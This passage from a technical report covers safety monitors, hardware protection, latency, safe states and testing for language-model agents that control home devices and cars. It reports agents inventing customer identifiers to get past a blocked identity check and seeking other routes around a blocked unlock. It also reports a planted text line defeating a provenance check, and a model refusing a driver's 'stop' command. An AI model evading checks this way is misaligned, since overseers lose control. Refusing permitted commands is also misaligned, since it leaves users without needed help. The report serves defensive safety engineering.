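In eight simulated driving scenarios, such as entering a junction on a red light, every run complied with the traffic rules. The scenarios and the driving rules came from an earlier project, and the simulated car used Baidu's Apollo driving software. The result shows that rules can correct a driving system in situations their authors expected, but not how well they would contain a language model that steers.

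One of these driving rules changes the car's following and stopping distances when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. Under the RSS values used above, 10 metres is enough distance between two cars travelling at up to about 28 km/h. A rule can therefore work well in city tests but be far too weak for a motorway.

AgentSpec intercepts actions inside the agent's software. An ordinary automation that switches on an oven would bypass it, and a crash of the agent's software could disable both the agent and its rules. Its option to ask the model to reconsider is not an independent check. For an oven or a lock, the rule belongs in the device's controller, which receives every command.

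### Checking the order of actions

Some commands are dangerous only if the agent skipped an earlier step. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce rules about the sequence of actions, such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". A similar rule for the home might require the agent to confirm that the oven is empty before starting it.

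While the model writes a tool call, Agent-C combines it with the record of earlier calls. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then checks whether the calls together could still satisfy the rules. If they could not, and the model runs on the developer's own computers, Agent-C can correct part of the call as the model writes it. Commercial providers do not expose enough of the model's output probabilities for that, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and asks for another.

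On simulated airline and shop tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more of the tasks, because the models had to find a permitted way to continue.

Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the state that the tools use. That assumption is reasonable for a test database but not for a kitchen, where someone can put a plastic tray in the oven a minute after the check. The oven itself therefore has to run the rule that opening the door cancels the confirmation.

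A monitor that only blocks calls also cannot catch a missing command. If the agent preheats a room and never switches the heater off, there is no bad call to reject. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the whole plan before the agent does anything. The model writes out the steps and branches, and a program called Dafny checks that each call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys the rules. A plan that left the heater on would fail if the rules required switching it off. If the check fails, the model can try again up to eight times.

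The model may still depart from its plan, so Soteria also checks each call during the task. If it blocks one, the plan shows the model which steps remain. In 207 airline, shop and computer tasks with four models, there were no rule violations in any run. With AgentSpec on the same tasks, 46.5% to 93.0% of runs had no violations, depending on the model and the type of task.

Soteria got its perfect score largely because it blocks any call that breaks the rules used for scoring, so the success rates are more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% under the best alternative. But no model using Soteria succeeded on more than 18.6% of the longer computer tasks. The extra planning also raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from about $0.32 to $0.80.

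None of these tasks involved a physical device. A plan can guarantee that an "off" command comes after "on", but it can't keep the hub running long enough to send it. A timer in the heater gives better protection because it doesn't depend on the hub.

### Writing the limits correctly

A monitor that enforces the wrong limit can report no fault during a fire. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and consider writing correct specifications the main bottleneck. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate planning tasks from ordinary language into a formal language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% followed the formal grammar but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

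GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better. These were also planning problems, not temperature limits for appliances. But the danger remains that a model will write a safety rule that passes an automatic grammar check and has the wrong meaning. Suppose the owner asks for the heater to stay off when the house is empty, and the model's rule checks only whether the living room is empty. The rule will run without an error, but it will also keep the heater off when everyone is in other rooms.

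Wang and colleagues saw similar mistakes when they had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. One rule did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Another banned pouring altogether, even to water a plant. In driving, the model's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios, but they did not specify the right behaviour at traffic lights. The household figures are hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues give 95.56% both as the rules' precision and as the share of risky cases the rules stopped, yet they also report a recall of 70.96% and say that some unsafe cases got through.

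People also make mistakes when they check rules. Soteria's developers (He et al.) had a model draft the rules and then checked them against each policy clause by clause, but they still found rules to correct and others to add while auditing their results. Physical limits are easier to get right because an engineer can write the water heater's switching condition as one inequality and test it with a thermometer.

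Rules can also become outdated when a home gets new devices or the agent gets new tools. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts AgentSpec rules automatically, using past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. On 291 runs, the revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for simulated robots. The paper suggests getting labels from users who approve or reject borderline actions. For a heater or a lock, this could make the rules less safe, because a family that approves every prompt out of habit would gradually train the monitor to permit more. Software could use such data to suggest stricter limits, but an engineer should review any change that loosens a limit.

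### What a blocked agent does next

An agent may still not be useful when its dangerous actions are blocked. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often invented customer identifiers to get past an identity check, and when the monitor blocked those, they invented others.

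Agents completed more of a similar set of tasks when Agent-C's or Soteria's checks were on, the opposite of the result in the customer-service study. That study used two fairly small open models, which may explain part of the difference. The other likely reason is that Agent-C and Soteria steer the model towards a permitted action. A water heater could do the same by replying that the highest available setting is 65 degrees instead of returning only an error.

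If a monitor blocks "unlock", an agent in a home could also look for another way to open the house, such as running the "welcome home" script or opening the garage door. A check in the lock covers every command that moves the bolt, but the garage door needs its own check.

Some monitors try to predict violations. One of them, ProbGuard, estimates the risk from earlier runs. Dantas and colleagues report that it reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65.37% while the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. About a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, so such a monitor could warn a household early, with a fixed limit as backup. The evidence is also thin. Dantas and colleagues gave their lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims they assessed, including those about translation and blocked agents, mostly because each rested on a single study in a narrow setting.

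A monitor is also limited by the records it receives. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through a monitor that required approval before risky actions. The monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so it had to flag every action of a risky type. This is another reason for a home system to log approvals, with the time and the state of the device.

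The monitor must also get those records from a trustworthy source, which for a door is the state the lock reports. When Kekatos and colleagues had the monitor check where information such as a payee's name had come from, one planted line of text defeated a simple version of the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

### Protection in hardware

A thermal cut-out protects a water heater even if all its software fails. Typically, a two-metal disc bends at a set temperature and opens the circuit. The cut-out has no network connection, and the agent cannot change its setting. The maker wires it in series with the ordinary relay, so it can interrupt the current even if the relay has welded shut. In the tank described above, the agent might choose up to 65 degrees, the monitor would act at about 67 and the cut-out at perhaps 85. A relief valve would release water if all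 of these failed.

Some thermal cut-outs close again when they cool, while others stay open until someone resets them by hand. The manual-reset kind is safer when a language-model agent controls a heater, because the agent may retry a failed command. With a self-resetting cut-out, the heater could overheat, cool and overheat again all night without anyone noticing.

Hardware can also detect when another safeguard fails. A microwave oven has switches that cut the power when the door opens. If they stick, another switch typically creates a short circuit that blows the fuse. The oven then stops working, so it cannot run with its door open.

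Such devices protect only against what they sense. A portable heater beside a curtain can start a fire while the heater's parts are at a normal temperature, so its cut-out does not trip. A plastic tray can melt in an oven well below the oven's maximum temperature, so remote start still needs the precautions described earlier.

### How much of the claim a monitor can carry

The model's error rate matters even with a good monitor. The household with 40 requests a day and one dangerous command in about 1,700 requests would need its protection almost nine times a year. IEC 61508 treats a protective function as rarely used only if it is needed no more than once a year. A cut-out that the maker chose for an occasional broken thermostat may therefore have to act much more often once an agent controls the heater.

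If the protection fails once in 1,000 times, this household can expect a dangerous event about every 114 years. A million such homes would have almost 9,000 a year. A second barrier with the same failure rate would reduce that to about nine a year, but only if the two fail independently. Barriers that share a temperature sensor, power supply or processor do not fail independently.

The monitor's settings also need protection. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, built a network gateway in which models propose security measures from a fixed list of ten and ordinary software decides which to activate. Their safety argument assumes that an attacker cannot alter the list or the deciding software. The same must be true of a home monitor's settings, because an agent with administrative access could otherwise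 raise the 70-degree limit, and the monitor would then allow commands above the original limit.

If sensors can measure a hazard and a simple action removes it, as with overheating water, the safety claim can therefore rest mainly on the monitor. When the danger depends on who is at the door or what is in the oven, the claim also has to rest on permissions, people and the quality of the model.

### Standards and government guidance on AI in safety functions

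ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes between AI that forms part of a safety function, AI outside the function that can affect it indirectly, and AI that cannot affect it because the system keeps the two apart. A model that decides when to cut the heater's power would be in the first category. An agent that sets the temperature of a heater that has an independent cut-out fits the second, since its mistakes affect how often the cut-out has to act.

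The report also sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can assure with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no set of methods is known. A general-purpose language model that made safety decisions would be hard to place in any class but the last. The possible safeguards the report describes include switching to another system when a fault appears and using a supervisor to keep the AI within limits, which are the main ideas behind Simplex.

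The technical report informs engineers but sets no requirements. Its successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements but has less standing than a full international standard.

In December 2025, cyber-security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes such as water treatment and power generation. They also want people to remain responsible for the process and operators to have a way to continue safely when the AI fails.

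The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure and does not bind makers of heaters or cars, but its reasoning also applies to them. In one respect, a home needs independent protection more than a power station does, because a power station has trained staff on duty who can take over from a failed system, while everyone in a home may be asleep at night.

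## Response time, lost connections and safe states

"Move to the right lane" may be a safe instruction when the driver says it and a dangerous one three seconds later, when a motorcycle has pulled alongside. A check of the wording alone will accept the command both times. Engineers therefore give such a command a deadline, the latest moment at which it can still achieve its purpose safely, and count a late answer as a failure even if it is correct.

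### Why the slowest answer matters more than the average

Suppose a driver travelling at 100 km/h sees stationary traffic 150 metres ahead and relies on a voice command to stop. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 48 metres:

v² / 2b = 27.8² / (2 × 8) ≈ 48 metres

The other 102 metres give the system about 3.7 seconds to recognise the words, interpret them and apply the brakes. If the system takes 3.09 seconds, the car travels 86 metres before braking starts and stops 16 metres short of the queue. If it takes 4.55 seconds, the car travels 126 metres before braking starts and hits the queue at about 71 km/h.

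The two times are the mean and the maximum that Feakins and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, so a designer who looked only at the mean would conclude that the car stops in time.

### The Talk2Drive experiment

Feakins and colleagues ran Talk2Drive, an open-source project for driving by voice, with four language models. A person spoke 30 commands to each model through a laptop microphone, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park. For each command, the model chose one of the project's scripts, such as "stop" or "change lane left".

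| Model | Mean delay | Slowest | Distance at 100 km/h (mean / slowest) | Same script as keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 51 m / 128 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 86 m / 126 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 101 m / 145 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (model only) | 105.07 s | 486 m / 2.9 km | 19 of 30 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest on average, but its slowest answer took longer than GPT-5.2's slowest. Speech recognition alone averaged 1.19 to 1.63 seconds, depending on the run, so the car would have travelled 33 to 45 metres even if the model had answered instantly.

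Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a reasoning model, which generates intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers also tried the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview but abandoned it because it was too slow. They conclude that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars. This conclusion is reasonable for a model that must answer before the car can act, but too broad for a model that plans ahead while other software drives.

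The last column of the table counts how often the model chose the same script as a set of fixed keyword rules. It does not measure accuracy, because those rules can be wrong. For "Please speed up", the rules choose a change to the left lane, and all four models did the same. Some disagreements look dangerous. In the Claude run, when the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the speech recogniser produced an empty transcript, and the model chose a change to the left lane. Ordinary software could prevent that by ignoring empty transcripts.

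GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models selected the stop script. For a driver who needs the car to stop, a refusal has the same effect as no reply, but measurements of delay miss this failure because the model replied promptly.

Newer models have replaced all four. The sample of 30 commands per model is also small, and the slowest of 30 answers is likely to be faster than the slowest of 3,000. Feakins and colleagues present the results as proof that such failures can occur, not as an estimate of how often they do. Their safety argument, which builds on these results, leaves both hazards unresolved.

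### Newer models and models inside the car

Delays of several seconds still occur. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four current models set the steering and speed of a real Toyota Corolla on a course of cones in a car park. The median time from a model's previous tool call to its next motion command was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 for Claude Fable 5.1. Each model had one trial of up to three attempts. The two GPT models ran in the same agent software, but Grok and Claude each ran in a different program, so the times do not compare the models alone. The task was also harder than choosing a script, because the models had to work out a path from camera images.

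The car moved at walking or jogging pace, but it typically travelled about four metres between the last picture Astra received and the moment Astra's command took effect. Astra still finished the 127-metre course on its second attempt, in just under five minutes.

Running a model inside the vehicle avoids the delay of contacting a data centre, but the model still needs time to compute an answer. *FactorDrive* (2026), a driving model that reasons in several steps, averaged 3.46 seconds per decision on a data-centre processor in its developers' tests. Small models can be much faster. The *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) project ran three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on a workstation, 300 times each. The slowest answer from each size took 186, 250 and 613 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 5, 7 and 17 metres. The project used those times as deadlines and added code that takes over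 when an answer is late, which is necessary because later runs may be slower than any of those measured.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed driving models on a computer in a real car. They set a deadline of 1.2 seconds from the camera image to the finished plan. Five of the six models met it when the researchers timed only the model's own computation, but only three met it when they timed the whole path and required 95% of plans to arrive in time. One model, DriveVA, needed 1.03 seconds to compute a plan but 1.50 seconds in all, because other software had to prepare the images and publish the result. Laboratory timings were also unreliable, since three of five models ran more than 10% faster or slower in the car on the same type of processor.

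The three models that met the deadline completed 14 of 15 trips on a 143-metre route, and the two slower models that drove it completed none of their ten. Delay does not explain the whole difference, because one of the slower models missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, which Huang and colleagues consider too little to account for its failures. The researchers tested the effect of delay more clearly by holding back the plans of one model that had completed every trip. It still completed every trip with one extra second of delay, but with two extra seconds the safety driver had to take over both times.

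The car travelled at no more than 4 metres a second, so it covered at most 4.8 metres in 1.2 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers that distance in 0.17 seconds. Testing a deadline at one speed therefore gives little evidence about whether it is short enough at another.

### A slow planner above a fast controller

A car needs steering corrections many times a second, and a language model that takes seconds cannot supply them. The usual solution is to have the model choose what to do next, such as turning right at the junction, while a conventional controller with a fixed deadline keeps the car on its path. If τ is the model's delay and δ is the time between the controller's steps, then the model's newest output is based on information that is k steps old:

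k = ⌈τ / δ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The car in Huang and colleagues' study had a 10-millisecond control step, so DriveVA's typical plan was 150 steps old when it arrived.

Old information does most harm when the controller repeats the last command. If the steering wheel stays at the angle that suited the start of a bend, the car leaves the road at the end of it. A controller that has a planned path can compare the path with the car's current position at every step and correct the difference. In simulation, Huang and colleagues gave the driving model SimLingo a deadline of half a second and repeated its last command whenever it was late, and the car collided on 80% to 90% of routes. When they froze the camera image for up to three seconds at a time but kept supplying the car's current speed and position, collisions stayed near their normal rate.

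A fraction of a second of delay can keep a driving system from completing its route. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a driving network completed at least 91% of routes when researchers added a delay of up to 100 milliseconds, but at most 8% when the delay was 200 milliseconds.

The planner can also run less often. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a system that skips the driving model on about 71% of steps in simulation, while feedback control keeps using current observations. With one model, this cut the median delay from 171 to 107 milliseconds, but the mean rose from 139 to 155 milliseconds because the occasional calls to the language model were slow. If a maker published only the median, its system would appear faster.

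Another option is to keep the language model out of ordinary driving. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a conventional driving policy proposes paths and a rule-based program checks each one. The language model helps plan only when the program has rejected every proposal, and the program checks the model's suggestions too. This greatly reduced collisions in simulation, though in some cases the vehicle avoided a collision but stopped because the system found no permitted way to continue.

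The system also needs a rule for when to stop following a plan made several seconds ago. In *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026), each plan comes with conditions for when it is valid and when the car must abandon it, and with a fallback. For example, a plan to overtake a lorry might be valid only while the left lane is clear for 80 metres, and the fallback might be to stay behind the lorry. The fast controller can check that distance without waiting for the model.

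The same division works in a home, where deadlines are looser. The language model may take ten seconds to choose a bath temperature as long as the water heater's switching rule cuts the power on time.

### Safe states in the home

A safe state is the condition a device should enter when it can no longer operate safely, for example because a sensor has failed or it has lost its connection to the agent. Switching off, a common first answer, is right for a portable heater but not for a freezer, which should keep cooling at its last valid setting under the control of its own thermostat.

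Smart plugs can't identify the appliance connected to them, so no single setting for power cuts is safe in every case. A plug that stays off after a power cut prevents a heater from restarting unattended, but if someone moves that plug to the freezer, the same setting leaves the freezer off and the food spoils. The owner therefore has to record in the hub what is plugged in, and it is better not to use a remotely controlled plug for a freezer.

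Switching a heater off is usually safe, but if central heating stays off through a week of hard frost, the pipes can burst or a frail person can be put in danger. The safe state for central heating is a low temperature that a local thermostat maintains, perhaps 8°C in an empty house and higher if somebody lives there. If the boiler is faulty, however, it has to stay off, and the household needs a warning.

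During a fire, people must be able to leave through the front door in the dark, without a phone, a code or electricity. A power failure alone should not let anyone in from outside. A lock can meet both requirements if its outer side stays locked and its inner handle always withdraws the bolt mechanically.

Some owners will also want the smoke alarm to unlock the door for firefighters. That could save time, but a false alarm would then unlock an empty house. If the inside handle works, occupants can get out without automatic unlocking, so the household can reasonably leave it out. Either way, the agent should never relock the door while the alarm is sounding, because someone who has gone outside may need to come back for a child.

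### The minimal risk condition of an automated vehicle

No single command can make a moving car safe. If its computer fails on a motorway, the car can stop in its lane, but a lorry may then hit it from behind. Some risk remains wherever the car stops. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

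The best place for a car to stop depends on what still works. A car that has lost only its connection can drive to a side street and park. A car whose cameras have failed may reach the hard shoulder if it still has a recent picture of the road. A car without reliable steering can only brake gently in its lane and switch on the hazard lights. A safety requirement should rank these options and specify which parts each one needs, including reserve power for the brakes and lights.

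J3016 also specifies who must bring the car to that state. At Level 3, the system can ask a person in the car to take over, but at Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system must reach that state without human help. A language-model assistant that asks the passenger what to do therefore cannot serve as the fallback at Level 4.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use, disrupted services across the internet. The first signs appeared at about 3:11 a.m. Eastern time, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Users reported that their Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working.

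One customer of Eight Sleep, which makes beds that heat and cool the sleeper, wrote that a partner's side had set itself to 110°F (43°C) and would not turn down, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Others said their beds were stuck in a raised position. These posts are unverified, but the chief executive acknowledged the disruption and apologised. A surface at 43°C only feels hot at first, but touching it all night can burn skin.

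Eight Sleep's beds have buttons for changing the temperature without a phone. But the buttons also needed an internet connection, according to *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*, so they failed along with the app. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* reports that Amazon had restored its services by 6 p.m., almost 15 hours after the first signs of the outage. Eight Sleep then announced an outage mode.

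Although no language model caused these failures, an agent that runs in the cloud would fail in the same way and leave each device in whatever state the last command had produced.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding and wait for the reply.

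According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, its cars met unlit traffic signals from about noon without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed their normal volume, staff took longer to answer, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The company counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that operated in the affected area that day. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for staff.

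If 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 200 cars send requests in the same minute, the last one waits five minutes. The real ratio of people to cars is unknown because Waymo declined to disclose it at a city hearing.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve robotaxis by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Authority also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had 829 cars in the area, so this is probably the number of stops. Some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025). Robotaxis also blocked one another, according to a Stanford CIS analysis, so staff might have had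 to free particular cars before others could move.

Waiting for advice is cautious when a single car does it at a dark junction, but it became a hazard when hundreds of cars did it at once. A safe state therefore needs testing for the whole fleet as well as for one vehicle.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. A fallback that needs a remote person is weakest in this kind of emergency, because the same event can create the need for help and cut off contact with the people who provide it.

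Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the confirmation rules dated from the company's early deployment. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests. It can also alert the whole fleet to a regional outage so that cars don't have to request confirmation at each dark signal, a Waymo manager told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is encouraging, but the company has not said how many crossings a person had confirmed.

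### Local control and manual override

These two failures lead to some requirements for devices that a language-model agent controls. First, a person standing next to the device must be able to make it safe when the agent, the hub and the internet are all unavailable. A tester can check this by disconnecting the house for a day and trying every control that makes a device safe, such as those that turn off the heater, cool the bed or open the door from inside. The Eight Sleep buttons would have failed this test.

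A manual override must also last. If someone switches off a heater by hand and the agent turns it on again a minute later to follow a schedule, the override has failed. The heater should refuse remote "on" commands until somebody at the device returns control to the agent, but lights dimmed by hand don't need this rule.

In a car with a driver, the brake pedal and steering wheel have to work whatever the agent is doing. All ten failed attempts in DrivingBench ended when the safety driver braked. A robotaxi has no such driver, so people outside the car also need a way to override the agent. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times during the blackout, and emergency workers once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Firefighters need to be able to move a stopped car without waiting on the phone. Their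 override must also keep thieves out, which makes it harder to design than an override button on a heater.

### Expiry and recovery

A hub that stores commands while a device is offline can deliver them hours later, as in the case of the oven that receives a noon "start" at midnight. The device should therefore accept a risky command only if:

current time − time of issue ≤ permitted age, and command number > last accepted number

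A device should ignore duplicate commands that arrive late. Suppose the owner unlocks the door, lets a visitor in and locks it again. If a second copy of the "unlock" message arrives after that, the lock should ignore it, or the door will unlock again. A device whose clock has reset after a power cut cannot tell how old a command is, so it should refuse risky commands until it has the correct time.

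How long a command stays valid depends on the action. The limit might be thirty seconds for starting an oven remotely and one second for moving a car window. A command to turn off a portable heater is still useful if it arrives late, so it needs no time limit, but a newer command from someone in the room should still override it.

Commands with a continuing effect need their own expiry time. A heater's timer could stop it after 15 minutes unless the hub renews the command. Similarly, each motion command in DrivingBench lasted between 5 and 60 seconds, after which the car braked. That was suitable for an empty car park, although the steering took about twice as long to respond from a standstill. On a motorway, braking to a halt in the lane could cause a crash, so the fast controller should take over when a command expires.

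When the connection returns, the hub should first read the actual state of every device, because people will have changed things by hand during the outage. It should then discard expired commands and ask before restarting anything that can burn or trap someone, or let somebody in. The freezer's thermostat should already be running before these steps begin. Fixed rules are better suited to managing this recovery than the model, because agents scored poorly on power cuts and cloud outages in simulated homes.

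When many devices reconnect at once, they can overload a service that has just recovered. Each device can wait a random time before reconnecting, so that a million heaters do not all contact the service in the same second. Waymo took a similar approach when it directed its cars to park and then brought them back to its depots in waves. The California Public Utilities Commission later asked Waymo for its procedures on rider safety during disruptions, and approved the company's expanded service in August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, but the commission's staff ruled that road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

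## How much testing is enough

If an agent handles 600 test requests without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 200. At that rate, a service that receives 20 million commands a day would have 100,000 failures a day. Tests are good at finding faults, but showing that a fault is very rare takes far more trials, and a change to the model can make the earlier trials irrelevant.

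### What each stage of testing can reveal

Makers usually begin with cheap tests that cannot cause physical damage, then move towards testing in real homes and on real roads. A request to start the oven at five o'clock shows what each stage adds.

Engineers can first replay recorded requests to the model and compare its tool calls with the correct ones. They can run thousands an hour, so they quickly find out if a model picks the wrong oven or the wrong time. Replaying the audio instead of a transcript also tests the speech recogniser. But a recording can't react to what a new model does, so if the model asks whether the oven is empty, the recording contains no answer. Similarly, if a new driving model brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the replayed camera images no longer match what the car would see.

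A simulated home or road changes in response to each command, and engineers can repeat a test that melts a plastic tray in a simulated oven as often as they like. But a simulator includes only the effects that somebody programmed. If it leaves out plastic trays, the tests will never reveal that an agent might melt one.

At the next stage, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real oven controller or hub to a computer that supplies artificial sensor signals. This reveals faults in timing and messages, such as a controller that accepts a "start" command sent five hours earlier. Engineers can also send the controller commands that the model has never given. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used a real Home Assistant hub to operate both dummy devices and real ones, such as a smart light. A maker could add a dummy lock to a setup like this to record wrong commands without opening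 a door.

In a supervised trial, families use the product while someone stands ready to stop it. The families make requests with the television on and phrase them in ways the engineers didn't think of, and the maker can see whether they read the confirmation prompts. But 20 homes making 40 requests a day produce only 24,000 requests in a month, and few will concern the oven. People may also be more careful when they know someone is watching.

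Monitoring after release covers far more use than testing before it, but by then a failure can hurt a customer. It also misses failures that nobody notices. No sensor will report a melted tray, for example, so the maker also needs complaints, repair records and a log of the commands that independent checks blocked. Blocked commands are especially useful because they are much more common than accidents.

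### Choosing test cases

Scenario coverage is the share of the relevant conditions that the tests include. For a headlight command, these conditions include the gear, speed, darkness, fog and wording of the request. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from different conditions. Those tests would find a fault that needs darkness and a moving car, but could miss one that also needs fog. Even testing all 59,049 combinations could miss a fault that depends on a condition the engineers didn't list.

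Tests should also vary the wording of each request. A language model can rewrite "lock the front door" in a hundred ways, and software can check that every version leads to the same command. A person has to check that the versions mean the same thing, because "lock up" could reasonably mean every door. The tests should include similar sentences that need a different response, such as "is the front door locked?" Otherwise, an agent that locks the door whenever anyone mentions it would pass.

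### Fuzzing a simulated home

Fuzzing automatically tries unusual inputs to find failures. A traditional fuzzer sends a program random or malformed data until it crashes. An agent can heat an empty house without any program crashing, so its fuzzer needs written rules for recognising a failure. *No Attack Required* (2026) applies fuzzing to the skills that agents use, searching for breaches of the skills' specifications that occur without an attack.

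Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, fuzzed a simulated smart home, a single room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner, a humidifier and a window. The outdoor weather followed a real weather station's readings from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 minutes, a language model playing the occupant received the time, temperature, humidity and device states and chose which devices to switch. Every minute, a checker tested the home against ten rules, such as "the heater and air conditioner must not run together" and "the window must be closed when everyone is away".

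Without the simulated occupant, the home's ordinary automations broke only four of the ten rules, and rarely. Adding the occupant made violations of every rule more likely. The home most often broke the rules on temperature, humidity and closing the window. Violations were more common in cold weather when there was no occupant. With an occupant, they were more common in hot months, with another peak in January. A test that covered only one season could have missed many violations.

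The study used Vicuna and Llama 2, both from 2023, to act as the people in the home, so it does not measure how safely a language-model agent would run the home. It also includes no comparison with real occupants, so the violation rates are not estimates for real households. Some of the odd behaviour may come from the instructions, in which one sample answer for the models to imitate put the room at 0°C and then, a few lines later, at 16°C.

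The rules also needed checking. One rule, as described in words, requires the humidifier to be on when the air is too humid, but its formula requires it to be on when the air is too dry. The formula makes sense, but a maker that programmed the checker from the description would have tested for the wrong behavior.

Fuzzing is most useful for the individual failures it finds, because engineers can replay each one and fix its cause. A maker could keep the simulated occupants, have its own agent control the devices, and add rules from its hazard analysis, such as never running an engine in a closed garage. The fuzzer could then vary the requests, sensor faults and message delays together.

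### What 600 clean trials show

Suppose every trial has the same probability p of failing, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 600 trials, the bound is 0.5%. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials do not show that it is. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 commands has about a 55% chance of not appearing in 600 trials. At 20 million commands a day, it would occur about 20,000 times a day.

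Each failure during the test raises the bound.

| Failures in 600 trials | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.79% | 158,000 |
| 2 | 1.05% | 210,000 |
| 5 | 1.75% | 350,000 |

A maker that corrects a fault and reruns only the failed request cannot claim the result in the top row, because the corrected agent has not been through 600 trials.

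Even the loosest IEC 61508 limit allows only about one dangerous failure in 167,000 household requests. To show that an agent meets it, a maker needs about 500,000 trials without a dangerous failure. At ten seconds per trial, 50 simulators could finish in a little over a day. Twenty families making 40 requests a day each would need 625 days. Testing an independent check is much faster. If a controller can handle ten test messages a second, 500,000 messages take about 14 hours.

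### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

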